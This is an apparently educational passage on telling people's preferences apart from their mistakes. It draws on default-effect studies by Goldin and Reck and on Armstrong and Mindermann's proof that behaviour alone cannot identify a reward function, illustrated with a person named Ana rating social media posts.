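Therefore, 40% of customers would share their data under either default, 35% would refuse under either, and the other 25% go along with the default. Among consistent customers, 40/75, or about 53%, prefer to share. Among all customers, the proportion is between 40% and 65%, depending on what the other 25% want. Without the last assumption, a majority could prefer one option even if a majority chose the other under both defaults.

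To narrow the range, a researcher needs evidence about the people who follow the default. One source is an experiment that makes people more or less susceptible to the default without changing their preferences, for example by putting them under time pressure. Goldin and Reck also analysed enrolment in company pension plans. A sizable majority of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. Employees who were more sensitive to the default were more likely to prefer enrolment, so the consistent employees were not typical of everyone.

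A chatbot designer could use the same reasoning by randomising which of two answers comes first. If position only ever pushes people towards the first answer, Ana must prefer the second when she chooses it, but when she chooses the first, she may be responding only to its position. Randomising would not reveal a mistake she makes in either order, such as always trusting the longer answer. In such cases, Goldin and Reck's assumption that consistent choices reveal preferences fails.

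### Separating preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that inferring a person's preferences from behaviour requires some assumption about the person's mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observed behaviour is π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Ana's four original ratings are an example, since every row of the table reproduces them exactly.

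| What Ana wants (caring, tradition) | How she turns it into ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.25 | She gives higher ratings to posts that match what she wants |
| −0.5, 0.25 | She gives higher ratings to posts that conflict with what she wants |
| 0, 0 | She wants nothing, and by habit adds half the caring score and subtracts a quarter of the tradition score |

More ratings wouldn't help. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

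A rule that favours the simplest explanation could favour an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. The second row is almost as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs. The third requires little more than a description of Ana's behaviour, which any explanation has to reproduce. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer than either, because it has to specify the size of every bias, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

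The result depends on which programming language the accounts are written in, since somebody could invent one in which the realistic account is the shortest. The proof covers languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture, with informal arguments, that realistic accounts are more complex than the absurd ones.

In practice, nobody would believe the second or third row, but some of the alternatives are plausible. Ana's late-night choices may express a real taste for humour or a lapse she regrets. If an algorithm shows her infuriating posts and she keeps replying, she may have come to enjoy quarrels, or the algorithm may have led her to act against her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the similar example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products.

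Armstrong and Mindermann's own reply is that people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. One example is the economists' assumption that more is better. For fruit, it rules out the equivalents of the second and third rows, because it excludes people who want less of everything or are indifferent to everything. A designer can't make the same assumption about tradition, because some people want less of it. The designer could instead assume that Ana usually gives higher ratings to posts she likes. That would rule out the second row, but it wouldn't settle whether her late-night choices are lapses.

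A researcher can assume a particular kind of bias, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. This works if the assumed bias is roughly right. Otherwise, the method may attribute the remaining mistakes to the person's preferences with high confidence.

One could also examine how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice, who has a strong hand, matches Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code to see whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner,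 provided the variables mean what their names suggest. Nobody can read Ana's reasons like that, although her reaction times or the parts of a post she looks at might provide clues.

Researchers could also ask Ana about her values, with a questionnaire or by showing her the choices that seem inconsistent. Her answers are also behaviour, and somebody who rated every post against her own wishes might answer every question against them too. Using the answers as evidence therefore requires assuming that people usually try to describe their values truthfully. That assumption fails when people exaggerate their admirable qualities, but it is much weaker than assuming that every like expresses a value. Asking her would also let Ana say whether she stands by her daytime or her late-night choices.
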